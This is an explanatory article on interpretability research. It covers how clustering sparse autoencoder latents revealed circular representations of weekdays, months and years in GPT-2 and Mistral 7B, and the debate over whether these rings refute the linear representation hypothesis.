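# Circular and multidimensional features found by clustering sparse autoencoder latents

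## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A circular feature is a property of a text that a language model represents as a position on a circle. The best-known examples are the days of the week and the months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that in two language models the vectors for Monday to Sunday, and for January to December, lie in order around a circle. Most researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, had assumed that each concept is a single direction. The circles also appeared in the output of sparse autoencoders, a general-purpose tool built on that assumption.

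### Activations and directions

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all language models, a layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Each component computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) compare it to a communication channel that each layer can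 write to and later layers can read from.

An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer, whether taken from the residual stream or from inside an MLP. A vector of 768 numbers can be seen as a point in 768-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The idea of a concept as a direction comes from this geometric view. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that, in an early word-prediction system, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so one direction seems to represent gender regardless of the word.

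The linear representation hypothesis extends this observation to everything a model represents. Call any property of the input that the model represents in its activations a feature. The hypothesis then describes an activation x as a weighted sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Here each vᵢ is a vector of length one for feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. On any token, most of the aᵢ are zero. One recovers aᵢ by taking the inner product of x with vᵢ, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. A neuron in the next layer also takes an inner product before applying its nonlinear function, so it can pick out such a feature in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this as one reason to expect features to be directions. The claim covers only how features map to activations, and working out from the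 text whether a feature is present may still take a lot of nonlinear computation.

Engels and colleagues separated two claims that had usually been grouped together as the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that every feature lies along a line, so it can vary only in strength. The second is that an activation is a sparse sum of features, meaning that only a few are present at once. A model could satisfy the second claim without the first by adding up a few features per token, some of which each occupy a plane and vary by position in it, rather than only in strength. Engels and colleagues disputed only the first claim.

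By then, the hypothesis that features are directions had considerable support. Researchers had found single directions for the truth of a statement, for latitude and longitude, and for the birth years of famous people. A network trained to play the board game Othello at first seemed to be a counterexample. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that it did not represent the board with directions, but Neel Nanda then found another way to describe the board under which it did. *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, treated this exchange as perhaps the strongest evidence so far, because the hypothesis's prediction contradicted the data available at the time but proved correct. The same notes describe the hypothesis as common but not known to be true. That seems right, because finding directions for some features, however many, does not rule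 out features of another shape.

### Superposition

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model trained on much of the internet surely represents more than 768 things. Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation called superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. This is possible because, for any fixed limit on overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

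Superposition causes interference between features. For example, five features can be represented in two dimensions by arrows of length one from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the inner product of its arrow with the sum of the arrows for the features present. If only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1, but the reading for each neighbouring feature is 0.31, as if that feature were faintly present too. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the reading for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1, an example that Levine (2026) works through in *Math for AI safety*. If feature 1 is present with a feature two corners away, its reading falls to 0.19 because their arrows point partly against each other. Interference can be much weaker with hundreds of dimensions, because the angles can all stay near 90 degrees. If features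 are rare, two that interfere will also seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues observed this arrangement forming in a very small network, which they trained to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A nonlinear step at the output, which sets negative values to zero, helped filter out the faint false readings.

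Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, likens the first of these outcomes to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most and lets one discard the rest. Researchers also use PCA to visualize 768-dimensional points by plotting them along the two or three directions with the most variation, which may reveal a ring if there is one.

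Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" how far the toy result carries over to real models. The definition of superposition has since become more exact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, requires both that directions overlap and that a single decoder of a given kind can read each feature back to within a set tolerance.

The pentagon's corners represent five unrelated properties, which the network has pushed apart to limit interference. The pentagon is easy to mistake for a circular feature, but the order of its corners has no meaning, whereas the points on the weekday circle follow the order of the days. The toy experiment could not have produced a multidimensional feature anyway, because the experimenters gave the network five separate numbers as input.

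### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores its features in superposition, nobody can read them off its individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network meant to recover them. Researchers train it on a large sample of activations from an already trained language model, and it learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), the Anthropic paper that did much to establish the method, sets it up as follows.

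The first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

Wₑ is a learned matrix, b_d and bₑ are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the list is one latent, which on a given token is either silent (zero) or active (positive). The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

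x̂ = b_d + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The vector dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i, also called a dictionary element or atom: the direction which that latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over the sample:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with latent activity, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the error. A high λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active latents, which is how Engels and colleagues write it, but a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training, so in practice a smoother quantity replaces it.

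Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Many latents had a recognisable meaning. For example, one responded to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences. When they replaced the MLP activations with the reconstruction from a 4,096-latent dictionary, the model kept 79% of the predictive benefit that the MLP provides.

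Many papers, including this one, call latents "features". The two words need to stay separate here because much of the dispute is about whether latents correspond one to one with the model's features. A latent has one decoder vector and one strength, so it is one-dimensional by construction. An SAE would therefore describe a model in terms of single directions even if the model contained rings and surfaces, and it has to use several latents to reconstruct points on a ring.

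Early results suggested that latents come in families. In their smallest dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three, of which one responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. They named this feature splitting. Latents in the same family had decoder vectors at small angles to one another. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

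Researchers use two other tools, linear probes and interventions, to check what an SAE or a suggestive plot appears to reveal. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on labelled examples to read a given property from activations using inner products. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in linear form, but the model may never use it, because, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out, a probe can easily pick up spurious or redundant correlations. To test whether the model uses the information, the experimenter intervenes by changing an activation while the model is running, for instance by subtracting one latent's contribution, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Michael Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's activations for the numbers from 0 to 100 trace a U shape, but that the shape played no causal part in the model's answers.

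### Hints of curved structure before May 2024

Researchers first found clear circles in networks far smaller than a language model. Ziming Liu and colleagues (2022) studied networks trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. According to Engels and colleagues, the networks that generalised well to unseen sums had arranged the numbers in a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) and later researchers reverse-engineered how such networks use this arrangement. In one method, the "clock" algorithm, the network represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, which wrap around after a full turn. This is strong evidence that a network can build a circle and compute with it, but weak evidence about language models, which learn from text of every sort and are under no comparable pressure to get one cyclic task right.

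In 2023, a curve was found in a real language model, GPT-2. The model has a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy in its input, and adds that vector to the one for the token itself. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, ran PCA on the position vectors of GPT-2 small and found that three dimensions account for about 90% of their variation, and that the positions form a helix in those dimensions. The helix was clear in all but the largest of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia plotted, though Yedidia could not explain why training produced it. A helix seen from one end is a circle, so Engels and colleagues credit this as an earlier circular feature in a language model. But the position vectors are a separate table of parameters that encode only a token's position, not its meaning.

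In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". To find what information such a head in Pythia-1.4B uses, they trained an SAE on the vectors for numbers, days, months and other ordered items, then identified the latent that mattered most to producing each number's successor. The latent for 13 was usually also the one for 3, 23, 33 and so on up to 93. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with the same last digit shared their most important latent. A linear probe trained on numbers to detect the last digit found similar directions, and it also gave the right answer for 94 of 102 items that were not numerals, such as months and letters. This result is a precursor to the work on circular features because numbers modulo 10 form a cycle. However, Gould and colleagues described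 ten separate directions, one per digit, which is consistent with one-dimensional features and doesn't require the digits to lie in order on a ring.

The idea connecting such families of latents to curves came from Anthropic. In notes from May 2023, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked how a network should represent a continuous feature, such as the orientation of a curve in an image. The possible orientations form a circle. A network could represent the angle with two neurons, one for its sine and one for its cosine, but the vision model that earlier researchers had studied used about ten, each responding to its own range of angles. Olah and Batson trained a toy network on features spaced evenly around a circle, where each data point activated a feature and its neighbours. The continuous ring broke up into distinct units, an effect they called "emergent discretization". They described the results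 as extremely preliminary and suspected that the finest divisions might be a failure of training.

Five months later, *Towards Monosemanticity* applied the idea to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues wrote that some features might be higher-dimensional "feature manifolds". A manifold here is a smooth low-dimensional shape, such as a curve or a ring, on which activations at least approximately lie. Some manifolds would have no unique description in terms of a finite number of one-dimensional features. Perhaps this was why latents kept splitting as the dictionaries grew, because a larger dictionary could always divide a continuous shape into finer pieces. They gave no example of such a shape, and their work made them more confident in some version of the linear representation hypothesis. But if their guess about manifolds was right, a group of latents with similar decoder vectors might be pieces of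 a single curved object, and one could look for that object by grouping such latents together.

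## How clustering latents revealed circles of days, months and years

Engels and colleagues based a search procedure on this guess. They grouped the latents of a trained SAE by the direction of their decoder vectors, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

### The procedure

Engels and colleagues grouped the latents using only their decoder vectors. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of vectors, and a clustering algorithm used these similarities to divide the dictionary into groups of latents whose vectors point in similar directions. The algorithm had no information about which words activate which latents, so if the latents for "Monday" and "Thursday" ended up in the same group, it was only because of the geometry of the decoder vectors.

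They then ran the language model on a large sample of text and passed each activation x through the SAE. For each cluster, they added up the contributions of its own latents and left out all the others:

r(x) = Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where i runs over the latents in the cluster

On the word "Monday", the residual stream also carries information about the token's position, the sentence's grammar and its topic. In a plot of whole activations, this other information could hide a small ring. In a comment on Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), a post about what the circles mean for theories of superposition, a co-author explained that reconstructing a true multidimensional feature would require several latents together. The co-author said the researchers wanted to see that feature with everything else removed.

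On most tokens, no latent in a given cluster is active, so r(x) is zero. Engels and colleagues dropped these tokens, which would only have added points at the origin. For the weekday cluster, this removed almost all tokens. In the GPT-2 SAE they used, four of the weekday latents are each active on between 0.04% and 0.09% of tokens, according to Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent in many published SAEs.

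The last step is to run PCA on the remaining points and plot them along the leading components, two at a time. Engels and colleagues looked for rings and other shapes by eye, and also computed two scores for how irreducible each cloud of points was. However, one commenter on Mendel's post pointed out that a four-dimensional cube could look like a circle in some two-dimensional views, and that a person would recognise only a few of its possible views. A ring in a plot is therefore a reason to investigate further, and there may be structure in more dimensions even when a plot looks shapeless.

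Another commenter ran PCA directly on the decoder vectors of GPT-2's weekday latents, without using any text. This recovered the correct order of the days, but the order was much harder to see than in the reconstructions. The commenter also noticed that these latents tend to respond to several days, with different strengths. That may explain the difference, because a reconstruction combines the latents in the proportions in which they are active on real tokens, and the decoder vectors alone do not contain those proportions.

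### Why a ring should produce a cluster

If a model represents the weekday as a position on a circle, an SAE could rebuild every point on the circle with two latents, but both would have to be active at nearly every point, because a single latent can only produce points along one ray. The sparsity penalty is lower when the SAE spreads many latents around the circle, so that the one or two pointing closest to a given position can rebuild it alone.

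For a circle of radius 1 and decoder vectors of length 1, the values of two latents must add up to at least 2 on average. Latents cannot be negative, so two of them can only reach the wedge between their decoder vectors, and the SAE has to use its offset b_d to shift the whole circle into that wedge. With ten evenly spaced latents, the total is smaller. It is 1 for a point directly in line with one latent, and it rises to at most about 1.05, for a point midway between two neighboring latents.

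Neighbours among these ten latents are 36 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.81. Latents on opposite sides of the circle have a similarity of −1, so the algorithm has to group latents through chains of similar neighbours rather than require every pair in a cluster to be similar. The simplest version that Engels and colleagues describe links every pair of latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. The ten latents would all be in one cluster at any threshold below 0.81.

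This argument assumes that the SAE is large enough, and the feature common enough, for the SAE to reconstruct the feature well. A ring should produce a cluster, but other structures can too, such as a family of latents that divide up a topic without any order among them. The plots are needed to tell these cases apart.

The first version of the paper, from May 2024, also proposed grouping latents by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. This would detect a ring that the SAE had represented with only two latents, because the two would nearly always be active together. But according to the co-author's comment, Jaccard similarity yielded no clusters as interesting as those from cosine similarity. That fits the argument above that the sparsity penalty discourages two-latent solutions.

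Engels and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to favor the threshold version. They had amended the superposition hypothesis to allow for features of several dimensions, whose subspaces are almost perpendicular to one another. Linking every pair of latents whose similarity is above a threshold ensures that no two latents in different clusters have a similarity above it, so the clusters should roughly match those subspaces. This reasoning is rather loose, because at the threshold of 0.5 that they used for Mistral 7B, two latents can count as separate when they are only 60 degrees apart, far from perpendicular. The algorithms that they ran on the two language models also don't give the same guarantee, since neither links every pair above a threshold, so the main support for the method has to come from the features it finds.

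### Tests on artificial circles

Before turning to language models, Engels and colleagues tried SAEs on data whose structure they already knew. The simplest dataset was a set of points spread evenly over a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. They trained one SAE with two latents and others with ten, for 20,000 steps each.

As the geometry requires, the SAE with two latents used both on every point and shifted the circle with its offset. Its sparsity loss was 1.93. In the SAEs with ten latents, the offset stayed close to zero, the decoder vectors spread around the circle, and only some latents were active on each point. Two runs from different random starting points had sparsity losses of 1.27 and 1.28, about a third lower than with two latents.

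Engels and colleagues noted that there is no natural choice of directions in this case. An even circle looks the same after any rotation, so ten evenly spaced latents work just as well if they are all rotated by a few degrees. Only the ten latents together describe a real feature of the data, the circle. Each latent responds to a range of angles whose limits depend on the training run, so a researcher who studied one alone might mistake it for a feature of the data.

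A harder test used two circles in a ten-dimensional space, in planes perpendicular to each other. Each data point was equally likely to lie on either circle. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 latents on these points. Some latents died, meaning they were never active, and almost every surviving one lay in one of the two planes. When the researchers set a clustering algorithm to find two groups, it separated the latents exactly by plane. Rebuilding the data from each group recovered the two original circles almost perfectly.

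This shows that the steps work together, and Engels and colleagues wrote that it encouraged them to try the method on real models. But the test was easy, because the planes were exactly perpendicular, no point involved both circles, and the researchers set the number of clusters in advance. In a language model, many features are active at once, their directions overlap, and nobody knows how many clusters there should be. The toy points also filled their circles evenly, whereas there are only seven days of the week and twelve months.

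### Settings for the two language models

For GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained and published for every layer. They report results for layer 7, a little over halfway through the model's 12 layers. According to Neuronpedia, this SAE has 24,576 latents, or 32 for each of the model's 768 dimensions, and Bloom trained it on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

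Engels and colleagues grouped these latents with spectral clustering. This method treats the latents as points in a network, where the strength of each link is the similarity between two latents. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the link strengths and uses them to give each latent a short list of coordinates. Latents joined by a strong link, or by a chain of strong links, get similar coordinates. The method then uses these coordinates to divide the latents into a number of groups that the user chooses beforehand. Its ability to follow chains makes it a sensible choice for finding rings. Engels and colleagues chose 1,000 groups, so the average cluster had about 25 latents. They measured similarity by the angle between decoder vectors rather than its cosine, which ranks the pairs in the same order.

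The researchers had no suitable SAE for Mistral 7B, a much larger open model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so they trained their own on layers 8, 16 and 24. Each had 65,536 latents and was trained on over a billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. The sparsity penalty used the square roots of the latent values instead of their plain sum, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which brings it closer to a count of active latents. Two latents at half strength incur a larger penalty than one at full strength, so training discouraged keeping two latents active together even more strongly.

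With 65,536 latents there are more than two billion pairs, about seven times as many as for GPT-2, and Engels and colleagues found spectral clustering difficult to run at that size. They wrote a simpler algorithm instead:

1. Link each latent to the two others with the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. Treat each link as running in both directions.
3. Remove every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5.
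4. Count each set of latents that the remaining links connect as a cluster.

If latents are evenly spaced around a ring, each one's two most similar latents are its neighbours on either side, so two links per latent are just enough to close the loop. But if several latents on a real ring crowd around "Monday", for example, they may link only to one another, and the ring would then break into separate days. On the layer 8 SAE, the algorithm produced about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents.

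The threshold of 0.5 is a free choice, so Engels and colleagues repeated the clustering with thresholds from 0.1 to 1, and with links to the nearest two, three or four latents. For each setting, they looked for the cluster that overlapped most with the original weekday cluster. The number of links per latent made little difference, but the threshold mattered more. When it was low, the weekday latents merged into one huge cluster with most of the dictionary, and when it was high, the cluster broke apart until each latent was on its own. The weekday cluster appeared across a range of thresholds in between, and the researchers judged this range to be reasonably stable.

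This makes it unlikely that the weekday cluster is an accident of one setting. However, the test covered only one cluster in one SAE, and measured only whether the same latents grouped together again. It did not show how many other rings might appear or disappear at a different threshold. Engels and colleagues expected better clustering methods to help, and suggested combining cosine and Jaccard similarity so that a pair of latents could count as close on either measure.

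### The rings

In GPT-2, three of the clusters that the researchers picked out by eye contained rings. One had the days of the week in order, one the months of the year, and one the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they found the days and months again, but no years and no other clusters that seemed both interesting and clearly irreducible.

The clusters did not contain exactly one latent per day. Neuronpedia's list "Day of the Week - Spectral Clustering Experiment", for the same GPT-2 SAE, gives an idea of what they contain. According to the site's machine-written descriptions, one latent on the list responds to "Monday", one to "Sunday", one to weekdays in general but Thursday in particular, and another to any weekday followed by a time reference. A person inspecting the latents one at a time would probably have noted four related concepts without investigating further.

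Mendel finds the order of the days interesting because superposition doesn't explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. If all that matters is keeping interference low, any arrangement of the seven days is equally good. The similar decoder vectors and shared subspace of the weekday latents are unsurprising, because feature splitting had already produced families of latents at small angles to one another.

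Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, if rotations and mirror images count as the same arrangement, so a random arrangement would put the days in calendar order once in 360 attempts. Twelve items can be arranged in almost 20 million ways. Engels and colleagues looked at many clusters, and at several plots of each, so the weekday ring in GPT-2 might just about be luck on its own, but the month ring could not be. Both rings also appeared in a second model with a different SAE and a different clustering algorithm.

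The Mistral rings also included words other than the days and months. Tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and the names of seasons lay among the months, with "winter" between December and January. Since "weekend" is not the name of a day, the ring cannot be just a stored list of seven names. These words lie where their meaning would put them, which suggests that positions between the days and months are also meaningful. The plots do not show what produces these positions, though. "Winter" might have its own latent that points between the two months, or it might activate the latents for December and January together, and their sum would fall between them.

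The circle of twentieth-century years is stranger than those of days and months. Monday follows Sunday and January follows December, but 1900 does not follow 1999, so the circle of years cannot reflect a calendar cycle as the other two seem to.

### Why the whole shape is a cone

The rings for days and months in GPT-2 appear in the second and third principal components, and none of the rings is visible in the first two. Engels and colleagues explain that the first component is an "intensity" direction, which measures how strongly the cluster is active on a token. Intensity also corresponds to distance from the centre of the ring, so a strongly active "Monday" lies farther out than a weakly active one at the same angle. The researchers suggest that the shape formed by all three components is best thought of as a cone.

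A cone is what one would expect if the weekday latents have something in common. Suppose each decoder vector has a part that all of them share, of length a, and a part that depends on the day and points to a place on a ring of radius b. A token for the day at angle θ, active with strength s, then gives the point:

r = s(a·u + b·cos θ·e₁ + b·sin θ·e₂)

Here u is the shared direction, and e₁ and e₂ span the plane of the ring. All three are unit vectors perpendicular to one another. As s grows from zero, the point moves away from the origin in a straight line, and the lines for all angles form a cone around u. The ring appears when the cone is viewed along its axis.

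PCA puts the direction with the most variation first. If the days are equally common and equally strong, the variance along u is a² times the variance of s, and the variance along each of the ring's two directions is b²/2 times the average of s². If strengths are also spread evenly between zero and some maximum, u comes first only when a, the size of the part the decoder vectors share, is more than about 1.4 times b, the size of the part that distinguishes one day from another.

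This would also have made the clustering easier. Latents on opposite sides of the toy circle pointed in opposite directions, but on a cone with a at 1.4 times b, they still have a cosine similarity of about 0.33. On the same cone, neighbouring latents for seven evenly spaced days have a similarity of about 0.87, well above the threshold used for Mistral. The real clusters will be messier, but the calculation suggests that the algorithm grouped the weekday latents largely because they all signal a weekday, and that the ring came from the smaller differences between them.

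The Neuronpedia pages hint at what the shared part does. Each page lists the next words whose scores the latent raises most. The lists for the Thursday, Monday and Sunday latents all begin with words such as "morning", "afternoon", "evening" and "night". These words are likely to follow any day of the week, so predicting them doesn't require identifying the day. The only obvious sign of a particular day is "brunch" on the Sunday list.

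The ring of years in GPT-2 lies in the third and fourth principal components, so the cluster varies more along two other directions than it does along the ring's. Intensity can explain only one of those two.

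## Three readings of what the circles showed

Researchers disagreed more about what the rings disproved than about whether they existed. Engels and colleagues took them as evidence against the view that all features are one-dimensional. Chris Olah of Anthropic answered that a feature can have several dimensions and still behave linearly, and that interpretability research depends on the linearity. Jake Mendel, writing at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the rings exposed a gap in the theory of superposition that making a few exceptions for circles would not fix.

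### The one-dimensional picture is false

Engels and colleagues stated their case by writing out two versions of the superposition hypothesis. The one-dimensional version, which they paraphrased from Elhage and colleagues, describes the activation on an input t as

x(t) = v₁f₁(t) + v₂f₂(t) + …

Each fᵢ(t) is a single number giving the strength of feature i, and vᵢ is the feature's direction. The inner product of any two directions lies between −δ and δ for some small δ.

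The multidimensional version looks almost the same:

x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + …

Here fᵢ(t) is a short list of numbers, and Vᵢ is a matrix with one column for each number. For a weekday circle, the list would be (cos θ, sin θ), with θ increasing by a seventh of a turn each day, and the two columns would span the plane of the circle. The limit δ now applies to every pair of unit vectors taken from two different subspaces. Many features could still be one-dimensional, and for those Vᵢ has a single column and the description is the same as before.

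The more important change is that the multidimensional version, as Engels and colleagues first published it in May 2024, requires features that are active together to be statistically independent. The one-dimensional version allows features to be closely related. Each multidimensional feature must also be irreducible, which roughly means that it does not split into parts that are independent or never active together. Under these requirements, the cosine and sine of an angle can't be separate features, because the sine must be 0 when the cosine is 1. They belong together in one two-dimensional feature.

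Engels and colleagues also studied how multidimensional features limit the number of features a model can represent. By a standard result, a space of d dimensions has room for about e^(Cdδ²) directions that overlap by at most δ, where C is a constant. They proved that it also has room for at least (1/k)·e^(Cdδ²/k²) subspaces of up to k dimensions each. For planes, k is 2, so the exponent is a quarter as large. If a space had room for a trillion directions, the formula would guarantee room for only 500 planes. Engels and colleagues took this to suggest that models use multidimensional features only where necessary, and with as few dimensions as possible. That would fit the small number of circles they found. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on how many subspaces fit, so the true number may be much higher. The proof also assumes that every feature has the maximum number of dimensions,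 as Engels and colleagues pointed out.

The formula for activations alone does not distinguish the two hypotheses. Multiplied out, the weekday term becomes cos θ·e₁ + sin θ·e₂, a sum of two one-dimensional terms, where e₁ and e₂ are the two columns of the matrix. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that one can always write a multidimensional feature as a sum of lower-dimensional ones, so their hypothesis is a stricter version of the one-dimensional hypothesis. Good reconstruction by an SAE is therefore not evidence for either. Their toy SAEs reconstructed a circle from two latents in one case and ten in another, and in both cases each latent had a single direction.

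This makes it slightly odd to speak of refutation, because a special case cannot contradict the general one. If the circles are irreducible, they contradict a claim that people usually attached to the formula, that the one-dimensional terms are the meaningful units a researcher should name and trace through the model. With Monday at θ = 0, a researcher who knows only the cosine cannot tell Tuesday from Sunday, because both days have the same cosine.

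Engels described the result more boldly in a later thesis than in the original paper. In the paper, Engels and colleagues called it a "significant refinement" of the one-dimensional hypothesis. They considered their evidence for multidimensional superposition preliminary and left open whether multidimensional superposition is the best description of what models do. A year later, in the MIT thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Engels wrote that the work had supplied "the first definitive evidence of causal, multi-dimensional features" and so had refuted the one-dimensional hypothesis. The word "causal" refers to experiments in which changing a model's position on the weekday circle changed its answers to weekday sums.

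"Refuted" is a fair word if the hypothesis is that every feature is linear. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adopt a distinction between a strong form, in which all features are linear directions, and a weak form, in which some are. A single genuine counterexample refutes the strong form, and they count the day and month circles as counterexamples, along with spirals that other researchers found for numbers and for the periodic table. No counterexample can refute the weak form, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. Yet they find that people usually mean the weak form, and that much of the literature uses the hypothesis only as a working assumption to justify tools such as linear probes and SAEs. So even if the thesis is right, it refuted the strong form, which much of the field does not need.

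The circle may also not be a genuine counterexample. The Othello network looked like one until Nanda redescribed its features. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes were 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but reached 99% at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer a similar redescription for the months. They trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. Every feature in this data was one-dimensional by construction, since a word was either present or absent, but the vectors for the twelve months still formed a ring in calendar order. They conclude that such rings do not necessarily undermine the one-dimensional picture. A ring is therefore not enough to establish a two-dimensional feature, and anyone defending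 the refutation needs further evidence. However, their result does not show that the rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arose in the same way.

### Linearity survives

Olah responded in July 2024 with a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes. Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.), traced part of the confusion to that paper's wording. It had called a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space". In Olah's view, this conflates the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The paper had even pointed readers to an appendix on multidimensional features, which the team never published.

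Olah proposed reserving the word "linear" for mathematical behaviour that meets two conditions. The first is composition as addition, where the contributions of features present together add up in the activation. The second is intensity as scaling, where a feature's contribution gets longer but keeps its direction when the feature is present more strongly. Neither condition limits a feature to one dimension.

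A ring can meet both. It satisfies composition as addition if its subspace is perpendicular, or nearly so, to those of the other features, though Olah notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding the sentence's topic to the activation then leaves the position on the ring almost unchanged. Intensity as scaling restricts the shape more. A stronger "Monday" has to lie farther out on the straight line from the zero point through Monday, so each point of the ring sits on its own ray. Points on the same ray have the same meaning at different strengths, so changing the meaning requires changing the angle. As the strength falls to zero, the whole ring contracts to the zero point, which a learned offset may move away from the origin.

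The cone from GPT-2 has this form, because changing a point's strength moves it along its line without changing the day. But the plotted cone is weak evidence that the model itself satisfies Olah's condition, because the SAE partly imposes the shape. When only one weekday latent is active, the reconstructed points must fall on a single ray, however the model's own activations are arranged.

Experiments on the activations themselves are more informative. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at layer 5 to points at many angles, and at distances from zero to twice the radius of the circle, and recorded which day the model then favoured as its answer. They concluded that the angle encodes the day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B affects layer 28, for points on and around the weekday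 ring. The effect was smallest near the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity stretched outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. In prompts that left the day uncertain, the activation varied mainly along the spokes, and much less from one spoke towards another. Distance from the centre therefore seems to act as intensity, or perhaps as confidence, as Olah's account requires. Gupta and colleagues doubt that the gaps between the spokes mean anything, which is a problem for the idea of a continuous ring but not for linearity.

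On this view, most interpretability work can continue with little change, and Olah thought it might even get easier. A linear probe for "Monday" is meant to detect one fixed meaning, which on a linear ring is a single ray, so there is still a direction to find. Adding a vector to push a model towards "Monday" works for the same reason. The Othello result is also still useful evidence, because it supported the mathematical behaviour. Olah describes a linear multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. But there is no reason to call one ray the real feature rather than another, so someone could list directions for ever without mentioning the ring.

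A failure of linearity would do far more damage. A weight matrix acts on each part of a sum separately, W(x + y) = Wx + Wy, so researchers can follow one feature through a layer while ignoring the rest. If the contributions of features did not add together, researchers could no longer read weights this way, and Olah wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board".

Olah was less sure about a possible third condition, that a model must be able to recover the strength of a feature by a linear operation without much noise. Rings make this difficult because neighbouring points lie in similar directions. For seven days spaced evenly around a flat circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a reading in the direction of Tuesday picks up Monday at more than half strength. On a cone the overlap is greater. Olah suspected that models bend such shapes into additional dimensions to keep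 their points apart. If so, what looks like noise outside the first few principal components may be part of the representation.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion more abstractly, by asking which changes to an activation space would leave a given claim about it true. An invertible linear map may rotate, stretch or shear the space, but it always takes lines to lines and planes to planes. Linearity therefore does not favor lines over planes, and Yao and colleagues cite the circles of days and months as two-dimensional features that are compatible with it. Such a map can turn the weekday circle into an ellipse, with the days in the same order but at different angles. It can also change the cosine similarities that Engels and colleagues used to form their clusters. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that the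 evidence for linear representations usually depends on angles or lengths that the hypothesis itself does not require.

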